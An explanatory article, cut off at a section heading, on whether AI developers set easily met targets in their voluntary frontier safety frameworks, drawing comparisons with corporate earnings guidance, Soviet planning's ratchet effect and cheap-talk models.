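# Self-set targets in voluntary AI safety commitments

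## What AI developers promise and how a target can be made easy

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer states which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it will do if a model has them. Frameworks apply to frontier models, which are the most capable models at the time or close to it. The developer writes most of the policy itself. It decides how dangerous an ability must be to require stronger protection, picks the tests, interprets the results and in some cases sets its own deadline for a piece of safety work. Listed companies similarly publish forecasts of their own profits, and many choose figures they can beat. It is harder to establish whether AI developers do the same with safety targets, partly because AI safety has no equivalent of the audited annual profit figure.

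METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first, took effect on 19 September that year. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve that had done so: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Zhu (2026) still counted twelve in *Silent Revision*, for which he gathered every public version he could find, 43 in all. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek are among the developers without a framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts regularly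 grade AI companies.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, *Trust but Verify*, 2026). The Californian law lets each company choose the standards and methods (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), so developers still decide most of what their frameworks contain.

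### A threshold and its safeguards

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which applied from May 2025 to February 2026, contained a threshold called CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Under a fuller wording, which METR reproduced in March 2025, assessors compare what attackers could achieve with the model against what they could achieve with the online resources available in 2023. Assessors assume that the attackers have money and up to a year but no specialist training.

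If a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must apply a set of safeguards that it calls ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3. Some of these protect against misuse and others against theft. Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page a non-binding plan from October 2024 that describes the misuse side as four layers:

- checks on customers who want looser restrictions than the standard ones;
- classifiers, which are separate models that scan questions and answers as they pass and can block them;
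- slower monitoring of conversations after the event;
- a rapid response to newly discovered jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its restrictions.

The security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without any of the four layers.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind set thresholds for much the same danger but measure it differently. OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's threshold measures additional harm compared with a baseline without generative AI. An older baseline makes the same model look more helpful, so the model tends to reach the threshold sooner. This difference is not apparent from the headline descriptions of the thresholds alone.

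### Thresholds, evaluation bars and dated goals

A capability threshold with its safeguards is a conditional promise that if a model can do certain things, the developer will take certain precautions. The promise demands little if only an extraordinarily dangerous model could reach the threshold, or if any model reaches it but the safeguards amount to ordinary security. Calling an undemanding target "low" can therefore be confusing, because its threshold may be high. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks; those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have none. Eight frameworks state conditions under which the developer would halt development of a model.

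Developers can't test for CBRN-3 directly, because that would mean letting novices try to build a weapon. They use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory work or trials that compare novices with and without the model's help. The evaluation bar is the result they treat as showing whether the model has crossed the threshold. A cautious developer sets the bar below the dangerous level, to allow for what the tests miss and for progress before the next round of testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that frameworks differ in these buffers and in how often developers must test. Most thresholds are described in words, so the bar has to be set elsewhere. xAI and Magic are exceptions that rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, while Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds, arguing that they offer "important flexibility".

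Dated goals are promises to complete a stated piece of safety work by a stated date, whatever the models can do by then. They became prominent in February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the roadmap as a public list of specific goals for the coming months and years, covering security, safeguards, policy and alignment (making models behave as intended). The goals are meant to be "ambitious but achievable". Of all self-set safety targets, dated goals are the most like a company's profit forecast, because outsiders can at least check whether something happened on time.

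### Slack

Slack is the gap between a target and what its setter expected to achieve anyway. Suppose a developer's engineers expect to finish a security audit on 1 March and the company promises it for 12 April, which leaves six weeks of slack. If the engineers' estimate follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of three weeks, the company has about a 98% chance of keeping its promise. If it had promised 1 March, the chance would have been 50%. The April date is a beatable target, meaning one that its setter is very likely to meet. The chance of success also depends on how uncertain the estimate is. With a standard deviation of twelve weeks, the same six weeks of slack would give only about a 69% chance, and few people would call that target padded.

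A developer can promise safeguards for models above a threshold without giving anything up. It may expect its next two models to stay well below the threshold, or it may be someone who would have installed the safeguards anyway, for example to keep competitors from stealing its weights, so that the promise adds nothing even when a model crosses. In both cases, the slack depends on what the developer expected, which it seldom publishes.

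There are four ways to make a target easy. The simplest is to set it low at the start, as when the company above promises for April what it expects in March. Companies have a good deal of room to do this with thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) concludes that companies produced theirs ad hoc and with limited justification. Its comparison of cyberattack thresholds shows that wording can decide whether a safeguard is required. OpenAI's "High" level depends on what a model can do, such as automating an attack on a reasonably well defended target from start to finish. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether the model adds expected harm "at severe scale". The same model could cross the first threshold but not the second, though this does not mean that Google DeepMind's is easy by design.

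A developer can also lower the target later. For example, if an audit is running late, the company could change "complete an audit" to "begin an audit" and report success. This is a loosening, a change that lets the developer do something the earlier text ruled out or skip something it required. A walk-down, a term from the study of profit forecasts, is when a company lowers expectations in several steps until, just before the result, they are low enough to beat.

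The other two ways leave the text of the promise unchanged. One is to test the model less thoroughly than a real attacker would. For example, a developer could keep the score below the threshold by giving its model a single attempt at each biology question, when an attacker could ask a hundred times. Trying to draw out everything a model can do is called elicitation, and by METR's count only seven of the twelve frameworks commit to it. Weak elicitation can be unintentional. Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or prompting the model to reason in steps. Anthropic judged the risk that it had substantially underestimated the model's abilities to be low.

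The last way to make a target easy is to grade the result generously. For example, a model might score 81 against a threshold of 80, and the developer's reviewers might decide that a few questions were ambiguous and that the model has not really crossed the threshold. This is easier to do with verbal thresholds than with numerical ones, because someone has to judge whether help is "significant" or "meaningful". In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

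### Why results alone do not reveal intent

A developer may meet its target because it worked well or because the target was easy. On 2 April 2026, less than six weeks after version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic announced that it had achieved two goals from its roadmap. It had launched a set of ambitious research projects and completed an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. The company could have met these goals so soon because the work was nearly finished when it wrote them, or because it made fast progress on hard goals.

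In the audit example, suppose an observer thinks the developer is equally likely to pad its dates by six weeks or to promise exactly the dates it expects. One kept date shifts the odds to about two to one in favour of padding, because a padded date is kept 98 times in 100 and an honest one is kept 50 times. Five kept dates shift the odds to about 28 to one. But this assumes that the honest developer does nothing when it falls behind. If it moves staff onto the late project and finishes on time, it too will have an unbroken record, and the calculation will overstate the odds of padding.

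It is also hard to tell why a company has loosened a target. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months. One round finished three days late, and the revised policy of October 2024 extended the interval to six months. The change may have been strategic, with the company making a target easier after missing it. Anthropic says the delay had allowed better elicitation and a longer interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. Its claim to have learned from the delay is plausible, because a rushed test can be less demanding. A company may also loosen a target because circumstances have changed. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Reviewers for its index called this a "moving goalpost". A company might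 reply that a pause by one developer achieves less when others will not join it, and the new wording is compatible with either view.

Zhu traced individual commitments from one framework version to the next and found that 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them. That figure excludes 173 wholly new commitments. If they are included, additions and strengthenings slightly outnumber the losses. The developers' own accounts of their revisions failed to identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. Zhu considers two explanations from the sociology of organisations. Under "structural secrecy", the people who write the summary know only about the changes they intended, which would explain the omissions but not why they favour the company. Under "decoupling", an organisation shows outsiders one thing and does another, which would make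 unflattering changes harder to see. The pattern fits decoupling better, but Zhu declines to infer intent, since people writing a changelog may simply be keen on the new measures they have added. His coding relied heavily on language models and had no second human coder, although repeat codings did not change the direction of the result.

Three kinds of evidence would help distinguish strategy from the alternatives. The most accessible is the timing of a change. A developer that rewrites a threshold a year before any model comes near it has less to gain than one that rewrites it the week before a release the old text would have blocked. Timing can mislead, because developers also learn most about a threshold when a model is close to it. Judging the timing also requires a complete record of versions, which does not exist. Zhu could not retrieve three known versions, and he found nine files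 that companies had replaced with altered text while keeping the same address or version label. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, observe that without changelogs an outsider cannot distinguish adaptation from weakening.

The company's expectations when it set the target would be better evidence, because slack is defined by them. Internal schedules, forecasts of a model's test scores and earlier drafts of a goal would show whether the company promised less than it thought it could do. Outsiders rarely see any of these, but they can sometimes make a rough estimate of the company's expectations from public trends, for example by extending the scores of its previous models.

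Who judges the result also matters. Anterola and colleagues point out that companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, which makes it hard for third parties to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. If an outside assessor runs the tests and reads the results, a pass is less likely to be due to gentle testing or generous grading. But the assessor learns little about whether the developer set the bar low unless the job includes asking how the developer chose it.

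## Why a company that sets its own target may set it low

An AI developer knows better than any outsider how long an audit will take or how its next model is likely to score. Economists studied the same imbalance in Soviet factories, where managers knew what their plants could produce and central planners had to guess. As Weitzman explained in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), managers who earned a bonus for meeting the plan had a reason to understate what their plants could produce, because planners who believed them would set a lower target and make the bonus easier to earn.

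An AI developer writes its own target, so it doesn't have to persuade a planner. It does need customers, governments and its own staff to find the target reasonable, and they are more likely to accept an easy target if they don't know what the company expects to achieve.

### The ratchet effect

Soviet planners also used each year's output as a starting point for the next year's target. This practice is called the "ratchet principle", and managers holding back output in response is called the ratchet effect. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled a factory manager who, over many periods, weighs the reward for a better result now against tougher targets later. Suppose a manager earns a bonus of 1 for each unit above the plan. Ten extra units earn him 10 this year. But if they also make his target five units higher in each of the next three years,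 he loses 15 in later bonuses and would have done better to hold back.

Planners could solve this by promising not to change later targets, but Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, stressed that planners mostly make no such promise in practice. In their two-period model, a productive factory gains if the planner mistakes it for an unproductive one. To get the factory to reveal what it can do, the planner may have to offer a higher bonus at the start than would otherwise make sense.

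An AI developer that beats its own target could then face a tougher one, set by public expectations or by law. If a company promises an audit in four months and finishes in two, people may expect two months next time. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to voluntary safety controls and audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord leaves open whether to "codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, as Gan notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). A company that expects governments to turn its best practice into a legal minimum has a reason not to show how much it can do, unless it thinks the law would burden its competitors more.

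The evidence for the ratchet effect is mixed. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) observed a substantial effect in laboratory experiments on firms and workers, but competition in the labour market nearly eliminated it. In *The Ratchet Effect*, Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020) used nine annual surveys of senior managers and found that targets rose after good performance. But managers who had done well tended to find their next target easier, probably because it rose less than their prospects did. This pattern was stronger where long-term commitments were more credible, which fits Freixas and colleagues' emphasis on the planner's promise. An AI developer can hardly get such a commitment from future governments or the public, so it may be in a position closer to the Soviet factory's.

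### Cheap talk

In economics, a message is cheap talk if sending it doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff and nobody can verify it. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) considers cheap talk from a sender who knows more than the receiver and wants somewhat different things. It shows that in equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, the sender reports only a range in which the truth lies.

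Suppose a safety project will take between zero and twelve months, with every length equally likely, and only the developer knows the true length. The government wants to plan for the true length, but the developer wants the government to plan for one month more. The developer can't credibly give an exact figure, because it would add a month, the government, expecting this, would subtract a month, and the developer would then add two.

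The developer can, however, credibly choose between "within four months" and "more than four months". The government plans for two months if it hears "within four" and for eight if it hears "more than four". A developer whose project will take exactly four months would like the government to plan for five. Five is halfway between two and eight, so this developer has no reason to prefer either message. Developers with shorter projects prefer to say "within four" and those with longer projects prefer "more than four", so they all tell the truth. If developers wanted three extra months instead of one, the government could not trust any message and would always plan for six months.

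In this example, a government that understands the developer's incentives is not misled on average, but it gets less detailed information. Vague thresholds, such as those that depend on whether a model's help is "significant", may arise partly for the same reason. The theory also implies that developers will be vaguer where their interests differ more from the public's.

Safety commitments are only partly cheap talk, which Kartik, in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, contrasts with theories in which people can withhold facts but can't falsify them. Outsiders can often check whether a company has published an audit, but they can't check when its engineers expected to finish the work. A company may also be penalized for breaking a commitment, for example under California's law on safety frameworks.

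### A worked example of a promised date

Suppose a company must announce when it will finish a piece of safety work. It promises a date T months away. Each month of delay in the promised date costs it 1 in lost credit, because a later date looks less ambitious, and missing the date costs it L. The time the work takes follows an exponential distribution with a mean of six months, so the chance of missing the date is exp(−T/6). The company wants to minimise its expected cost:

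T + L × exp(−T/6)

Moving the date back by a month loses the company 1 unit of credit and reduces the expected loss from a miss by about (L/6) × exp(−T/6). The best date makes these equal, so T = 6 ln(L/6) and the chance of missing it is 6/L. If the company would lose 12 units by missing the date, it promises the work in 4.2 months and misses half the time. If it would lose 60, it promises the work in 13.8 months and misses one time in ten.

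The work takes six months on average in both cases, so the heavier penalty makes the company's record look much better without getting anything done sooner. Penalizing only missed targets therefore leads companies to set easier ones. Weitzman's 1976 paper contains a similar result for a new Soviet bonus scheme under which factories chose their own output targets. A larger penalty for falling short led to lower targets.

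The best date and the chance of missing it depend on the size of the penalty, L, relative to the credit for an early date. If each month of delay reduces the credit by c instead of 1, the best date is 6 ln(L/(6c)) and the chance of a miss is 6c/L.

| Credit lost per month of delay | Cost of a missed date | Promised date | Chance of missing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 4.2 months | 50% |
| 1 | 60 | 13.8 months | 10% |
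| 5 | 60 | 4.2 months | 50% |
| 0.25 | 12 | 12.5 months | 12.5% |

If the penalty for missing a target and the credit for ambition both rise fivefold, the company will choose the same date. Even when the penalty is small, the company can choose an easy target if outsiders give it little credit for an early date.

The example assumes that the company can't speed up the work. Weitzman also considered a factory that can make up a shortfall through extra effort. If the effort costs less than the penalty, the factory always reaches its target, and raising the penalty further doesn't lower the target. Penalties are therefore less likely to make a company set a low target for work it can speed up with more staff or money, such as installing security equipment, than for research whose difficulty nobody knows.

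The company may also be able to change its promise. Suppose the penalty is 60 for missing the date but only 12 for changing it beforehand. The company then behaves as if the penalty for a miss were 12. It promises to finish in 4.2 months and changes the date half the time. Because the work might still finish on time, the company waits until the last moment when the change still passes for a revision. An ambitious date is therefore weak evidence of a demanding commitment if the company can change it with little penalty.

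### Reasons to choose a hard target

A company can benefit from setting an ambitious target. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, treats safety statements as signals to workers, competitors, customers and regulators, who may interpret the same statement differently. A demanding target might help a developer recruit researchers who worry about AI risk, reassure a bank that wants to use its models, or convince a government that it can delay regulation. In the worked example, all of these benefits add to the credit the company gets for an early date.

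A demanding target earns a company credit only if the audience can tell that it is demanding. Rosenstock points out that companies can send some signals without substantially changing their behaviour, while signals that require more of them may be incompatible with competitive success. If a careless company can copy a careful one's announcement without changing what it does, the announcement earns either company little credit. An outsider can see that a company has promised an audit in six months, but may not know whether six months is fast.

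Companies also need targets to coordinate their own work. Weitzman thought this was the main reason for planning, because other factories depended on getting the promised amount of an intermediate good and any surplus was practically worthless. A developer's product team likewise can't schedule a release sensibly if the safeguards team has padded its date by eight months. The company therefore needs accurate internal targets, but it could still work to a tight private schedule and publish a loose one. A hard public goal helps coordination only if the risk of embarrassment makes teams cooperate when an internal deadline would not.

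### Races and sanctions

A hard target that slows a company down does more commercial harm when the company has competitors. Gan models three AI labs that each gain commercially from advancing faster but share the risk of a catastrophe. In the main scenario, labs that race face a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power goes into capability research would cut this to 6%. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down partway and the risk falls to 57%, about 27% of the reduction under the common rule. Gan took the 75% from a hypothetical scenario, so the results illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts.

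In this model, labs would break a voluntary pledge to go slowly because each would gain by speeding up again. A lab that foresees this has a reason to promise things that don't affect its speed. The White House accord contains no penalties and no limits on speed, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms partly as "police yourselves". Anterola and colleagues observe that strict safeguards also achieve less when other companies lack comparable ones. A developer acting alone therefore accepts all the drawbacks of a demanding threshold for only part of the benefit.

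The pressure may be greatest on developers that are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were more inclined to choose unsafe development when they were losing, and they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Weaker standards could spread between developers in the same way. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that under voluntary commitments, when one lab weakens its standards, others have a market incentive to follow.

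Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more optimistic about restraint without government. They model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the firms get too far ahead of safety, they risk a disaster that would permanently end profits for both. The firms race when the risk is low and slow down to let safety catch up when it is high. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible. Their result differs from Gan's partly because Gan's labs each choose a constant pace, while these firms can respond to each other. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their latest capabilities for a while, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

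Sanctions can also support a pledge. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, simulated a race in which developers may pledge to take safety precautions in every round, and only those who break a pledge face punishment. In one example, skipping precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast. When the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, each developer prefers to skip them, even though everyone would be better off if all developers took them. Within that range, voluntary pledges with sanctions led to less unsafe development than punishing all unsafe developers did, especially when punishing others also set the punisher back. At lower risk, developers who had never pledged remained free to innovate. When punishment was inefficient, some developers pledged and then broke their pledge.

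In this model, developers can keep, break or refuse a fixed pledge, but they can't choose a less demanding one. If they wrote their own pledges, stronger sanctions could push them towards undemanding ones, as in the example of the promised date. A pledge can also be weak because it is easy to leave. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (2025), a theoretical study that is not about AI, finds that a free exit makes players more willing to accept a commitment, but most then leave the game instead of cooperating. A developer that can rewrite its framework whenever it likes has a similarly easy exit.

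### Testable predictions

If companies choose targets they can easily meet, three patterns should appear:

- Results cluster just on the passing side of the target, as researchers have looked for in companies' profit forecasts, with few results just on the failing side.
- Companies loosen targets shortly before a result is due, when they know they are likely to miss.
- Targets are softer where misses are punished more, for example in frameworks published after a law has made them enforceable.

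Both the ratchet effect and honest effort would make results cluster at targets. A company that beats its target by a wide margin invites a tougher one, so it has a reason to avoid doing so. Teams that work harder as a deadline approaches will often finish just in time, and those of Weitzman's factories that can easily increase their effort also end up exactly at their targets whenever they would otherwise have fallen short. Signs of extra effort, such as staff moved from other projects or a postponed product release, would suggest that the target was not easy.

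A company could also loosen a target late because it has learned something new. But learning should sometimes lead companies to tighten a target, so a series of late changes that all make targets easier would be more suspicious than a mix of easier and harder ones.

The prediction about punishment is the hardest to test because it holds only if companies still get the same credit for ambitious targets and can't cheaply speed up the work, and a new law may change both. The most useful test would compare enforceable and unenforceable promises made by the same company at the same time.

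## Evidence from earnings guidance

Listed companies in the United States report their profits every quarter, so researchers can compare tens of thousands of results with forecasts. Most forecasts come from analysts at banks and brokerage firms, who estimate each company's earnings per share (its profit divided by its number of shares). Investors expect the company to reach the average or median of these estimates, called the consensus. Earnings guidance is what managers tell analysts or the public about future profits.

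### How a forecast becomes beatable

Suppose analysts begin the year expecting a company to earn $1.10 per share, while its finance chief expects $1.02. She mentions that costs are rising, and the analysts cut their forecasts to $1.06. She later hints that orders are weak, and the consensus falls to $1.00. The company then reports $1.02 and beats expectations by two cents, although it earned eight cents less than analysts first predicted.

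*The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, 2004) cites research in which investors paid more for companies that beat the latest forecast, even if guidance had lowered it beforehand. This suggests that a company can gain by guiding forecasts down, which would not work if investors compared the result with the first forecast. Share prices also fall further after a miss than they rise after a beat of the same size.

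Analysts depend on managers for information, and their employers may hope to earn fees by selling the company's new shares. Hu and Li (2025), in *Expectation management through private interactions*, found that both motives made analysts more cooperative in private meetings with companies. The guidance worked better in meetings held after the financial year had ended, when managers presumably had a good idea of the result.

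### The walk-down and insider sales

Richardson and colleagues tested whether forecasts become beatable when managers stand to gain most. They matched analysts' forecasts from 1984 to 2001, covering 53,653 company-quarters, with new share issues and with trades by directors and officers in the 20 trading days after each earnings announcement. Managers want a high share price when they are about to sell, so if they guide forecasts down, beatable forecasts should be more common before those sales.

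The last forecast was at or below the reported profit in 66% of quarters after which insiders sold more shares than they bought, compared with 54% of other quarters. When the first forecast was too high, the last was at or below the reported profit in 27% of quarters if insiders then sold, compared with 21% otherwise, so most forecasts that started too high stayed too high even before insider sales. Richardson and colleagues call the quarterly effect modest and report a larger one for annual forecasts, more than 70% of which start too high.

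Forecasts fell towards actual earnings throughout the period, but the median forecast ended below them only in the 1990s. By then, share options had become a large part of executives' pay, and a 1991 rule change let managers exercise options and sell the shares immediately. The timing fits the theory, but many other things also changed in the 1990s.

Insiders might also have sold because unexpectedly good results had raised the share price. The switches from high to low forecasts fit guidance better but don't rule this out, because the researchers couldn't observe the managers' hints or intentions. Cotter, Tuna and Wysocki's *Expectations Management and Beatable Targets* (2006) gives more direct evidence of guidance. It found that analysts' switches to low forecasts were concentrated around the release of managers' own forecasts. Matsumoto's *Management's Incentives to Avoid Negative Earnings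 Surprises* (2002) links the behaviour to further motives. Companies were more likely to avoid a miss if they faced a high risk of lawsuits, depended heavily on the confidence of customers and suppliers, or had more institutional investors.

### What finance executives say

For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 executives, mostly chief financial officers, and interviewed executives at 20 companies. Of those surveyed, 86.3% agreed that meeting earnings benchmarks builds credibility with investors, and 78% said they would give up some economic value for smoother earnings. The second figure concerns smooth earnings and doesn't measure how many companies set easy targets.

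The evidence on guidance comes from the interviews, in which most of the finance chiefs said they guided analysts to a figure below the company's internal target, to improve the chance of a pleasant surprise. The gap between the two figures was deliberate slack. Many followed the rule "under-promise and over-deliver". Several also preferred to beat a forecast only slightly, because a large beat might lead analysts to "ratchet up" their expectations. Some companies whose profits had become hard to predict had stopped giving guidance.

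Only 10.4% of the executives approached answered the survey, and people may describe their motives inaccurately, but executives have little reason to invent an unflattering habit. 80% of respondents also said they would cut spending on research, advertising or maintenance to meet an earnings target. A company that barely meets its target may have given up something more valuable to do so. Similarly, an AI developer could finish a promised audit on time by taking staff away from safety work it had not promised.

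### Public and confidential forecasts in Japan

Japanese data allow a more direct measurement of slack. Stock exchanges there effectively require companies to publish forecasts of their sales and profits, and the Ministry of Finance collects forecasts of the same figures in a confidential survey. *How and Why Do Managers Use Public Forecasts to Guide the Market?* (Charoenwong, Kimura and Kwan, 2020) compares the public and confidential forecasts of about 1,800 listed companies a year.

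The public forecasts were lower than the confidential ones. For sales, the gap was as large as the interquartile range of the forecast errors (the spread of the middle half). For profits, it was about a tenth of that range. Results bunched just above the public profit forecasts but not above the confidential ones, and the gap was wider where bonuses made up more of managers' pay. The confidential figures may not be exactly what managers believed, but they helped predict how much companies later invested.

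Both sets of forecasts were nevertheless too high on average. A company can build slack into its public target and still miss it if its private expectations were too optimistic. A missed target therefore doesn't prove that the company set itself a hard one.

When companies named finance as their most pressing problem, especially if they relied on issuing shares, the gap reversed and they published forecasts above their confidential ones. This is compatible with the American finding that forecasts are easier to beat around share sales, because the timing differs. A company that will sell shares after the result wants a low forecast that it can beat, while one that needs money sooner wants the forecast itself to impress investors.

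Managers can also lower their own forecasts without help from analysts. *Management Forecasts in Japan* (Kato, Skinner and Kunimura, 2009) found that managers' first forecasts for the year were systematically too high and that managers lowered them as the year went on.

Some slack enters a forecast before top managers choose the public figure. In a study of Japanese listed companies summarised by the American Accounting Association, those with greater participation in budgeting tended to issue more pessimistic public forecasts. Each extra point on a seven-point participation scale raised the chance of a pessimistic forecast by about three percentage points, and the effect was stronger where lower-level managers' pay depended closely on performance. The leaders of an AI company might likewise publish an easy deadline in good faith because their engineers had padded the estimate.

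### Other explanations for the walk-down

Analysts can produce beatable forecasts without prompting. Chicago Booth's *How to Listen for the Hidden Data in Earnings Calls* describes research by Berger, Ham and Kaplan, who found that analysts leave good news out of their quarterly forecasts. They convey it in other ways, such as raising their share price targets or saying outright that they expect the company to beat the forecast. This gives managers a low target while still informing clients who read the whole report.

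Forecasts may also start too high because profits are hard to predict. *The Interactive Role of Difficulty and Incentives in Explaining the Annual Earnings Forecast Walkdown* (Bradshaw, Lee and Peterson, 2016) argues that difficulty and incentives work together, because analysts can more easily justify an optimistic forecast when many outcomes are plausible. Forecasts of national economic growth also start high and then fall, even though forecasters linked to the Federal Reserve face much less outside pressure. Downturns are harder to forecast than recoveries because they are steeper. Difficulty explains high early forecasts better than it explains low final ones, because a forecaster who was only correcting a mistake would have no reason to go below the right figure.

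It is less obvious why investors keep rewarding companies for beating forecasts that the companies themselves talked down. *Expectations Management* (Versano and Trueman, 2013) shows that the reward can be rational. In its model, profit has a lasting part, which depends on the company's quality, and a temporary part, which depends on market conditions. Investors learn about those conditions from the analyst's latest forecast.

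Suppose a company's profit is 10 above normal and 80% of the lasting part will recur next period. If the analyst forecast 9, investors attribute the remaining 1 to the company's quality, which is the lasting part, and value the company at 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 10.8 above normal. If the analyst forecast 11, they conclude that the company did worse than conditions allowed and value it at 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 9.2 above normal. The lower forecast makes the same profit look more impressive, so the manager gains by privately persuading the analyst to lower it.

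The reward depends on reliable accounts. If reported profits contain enough random error, investors use the forecast as evidence of what the company really earned, and a low forecast lowers the share price. In this example, the reward reverses once the variance of the error exceeds 80% of the variance of the lasting part.

### Whether the pattern has lasted

Regulators tightened the rules after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies in 2001 and 2002. *Meeting or Beating Analyst Expectations in the Post-Scandals World* (Koh, Matsumoto and Rajgopal, 2007) compared the years before the scandals with 2003 to mid-2006. The share-price reward for meeting a forecast or beating it by up to a cent disappeared, and fewer companies landed in that range. Managers relied less on accounting choices to reach forecasts and more on guiding analysts to lower them. The evidence for this last change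 is mixed, since a working paper by Bartov and Cohen found that this guidance became less common too.

Managers now usually publish forecasts with their current results, which gives them less chance to lower expectations just before an announcement. Baginski, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *The association between current earnings surprises and the ex post bias*, studied 29,559 such forecasts from 2001 to 2019. After a company beat expectations by more than two cents, its next forecast tended to be too low, which is consistent with the ratchet effect. After a miss, the next forecast tended to be too high, perhaps because managers wanted to reassure investors.

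Honest managers could make both errors if they expected profits to return to normal after an unusual result. But the errors were larger when fewer analysts followed the company, the risk of lawsuits was lower, the forecast was made further in advance, or managers had more reason to worry about their careers. Baginski and colleagues conclude that the bias may be partly intentional, though they acknowledge that archival data can't establish intent.

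### How far the comparison with AI developers holds

A listed company in the United States has to persuade outside analysts to lower their forecasts if it wants an easier target. AI developers write their own targets and face no established consensus on, say, when a security audit should be finished. They can therefore set easy targets more readily, which is consistent with the larger errors that Baginski and colleagues found at companies with fewer analysts. Slack is also harder to detect because nobody has recorded an independent expectation. The Japanese companies are a closer parallel, since they publish their own forecasts. Their behaviour gives some reason to expect that AI developers' public dates will be later than their internal ones, but it doesn't show how much later.

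Audited accounts also make it fairly clear whether a company has reached its forecast, even though managers have some discretion over the figures. An AI developer that judges its own results against a threshold stated in words can grade itself generously instead of lowering the threshold, so an unchanged threshold is weaker evidence of restraint than an unchanged profit forecast. If outside assessors graded the results instead, Koh and colleagues' results suggest that developers might put more effort into softening the targets.

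Unreliable results could also make easy targets less attractive. In Versano and Trueman's model, investors rely more on the forecast when the accounts are noisy, so a low forecast hurts the company. If safety tests reveal little about how dangerous a model is, customers and governments may similarly judge a developer by how demanding its promises look. This applies less to goals with deadlines, which are easier to check.

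Statistical tests for beatable targets work poorly on AI safety commitments because there are too few cases. A researcher would need about 260 independent results in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 54% and 66%, and about 790 for the difference between 21% and 27%. Zhu found only 43 versions of safety frameworks, and many of the commitments in them have never come due. Outsiders also have less chance to learn a developer's habits. In Baginski and colleagues' data, investors corrected for biased forecasts more quickly when the manager had a history of making them.

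The penalties for missing a target also differ. A company that misses its forecast can lose part of its market value within a day, and its managers may lose money on their own shares. A developer that misses a safety goal mainly loses reputation, and only if people notice. Developers therefore probably feel less pressure to choose a date they are sure to meet, unless they also get little credit for an early one.

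Legal penalties could add to the pressure, but the evidence from companies is mixed. Companies at greater risk of lawsuits were more likely to meet or beat analysts' forecasts, yet their managers' forecasts were less biased. The threat of a lawsuit seems to discourage both unpleasant surprises and misleading forecasts. A law that penalized only missed safety goals would do nothing to discourage misleading forecasts.

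The timing of the reward is probably the most useful part of the comparison. High forecasts came from the Japanese companies that needed money soon, and low ones came from those that could wait for the result. An AI developer that wants credit on the day it makes a promise, for example while a legislature is debating regulation, has a reason to announce an ambitious goal and loosen it before the result is due. A developer that expects most of its credit on completion has more reason to choose a modest goal from the start.

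## Experiments and field studies of other self-set targets

Researchers who study profit forecasts can rarely find out what managers privately expected. This is easier in a laboratory, where an experimenter can estimate, before people choose a target, how much they will produce. Accounting researchers ran such experiments in the 1980s to study budgets, which in this literature include output targets as well as spending limits.

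### Slack in budget experiments

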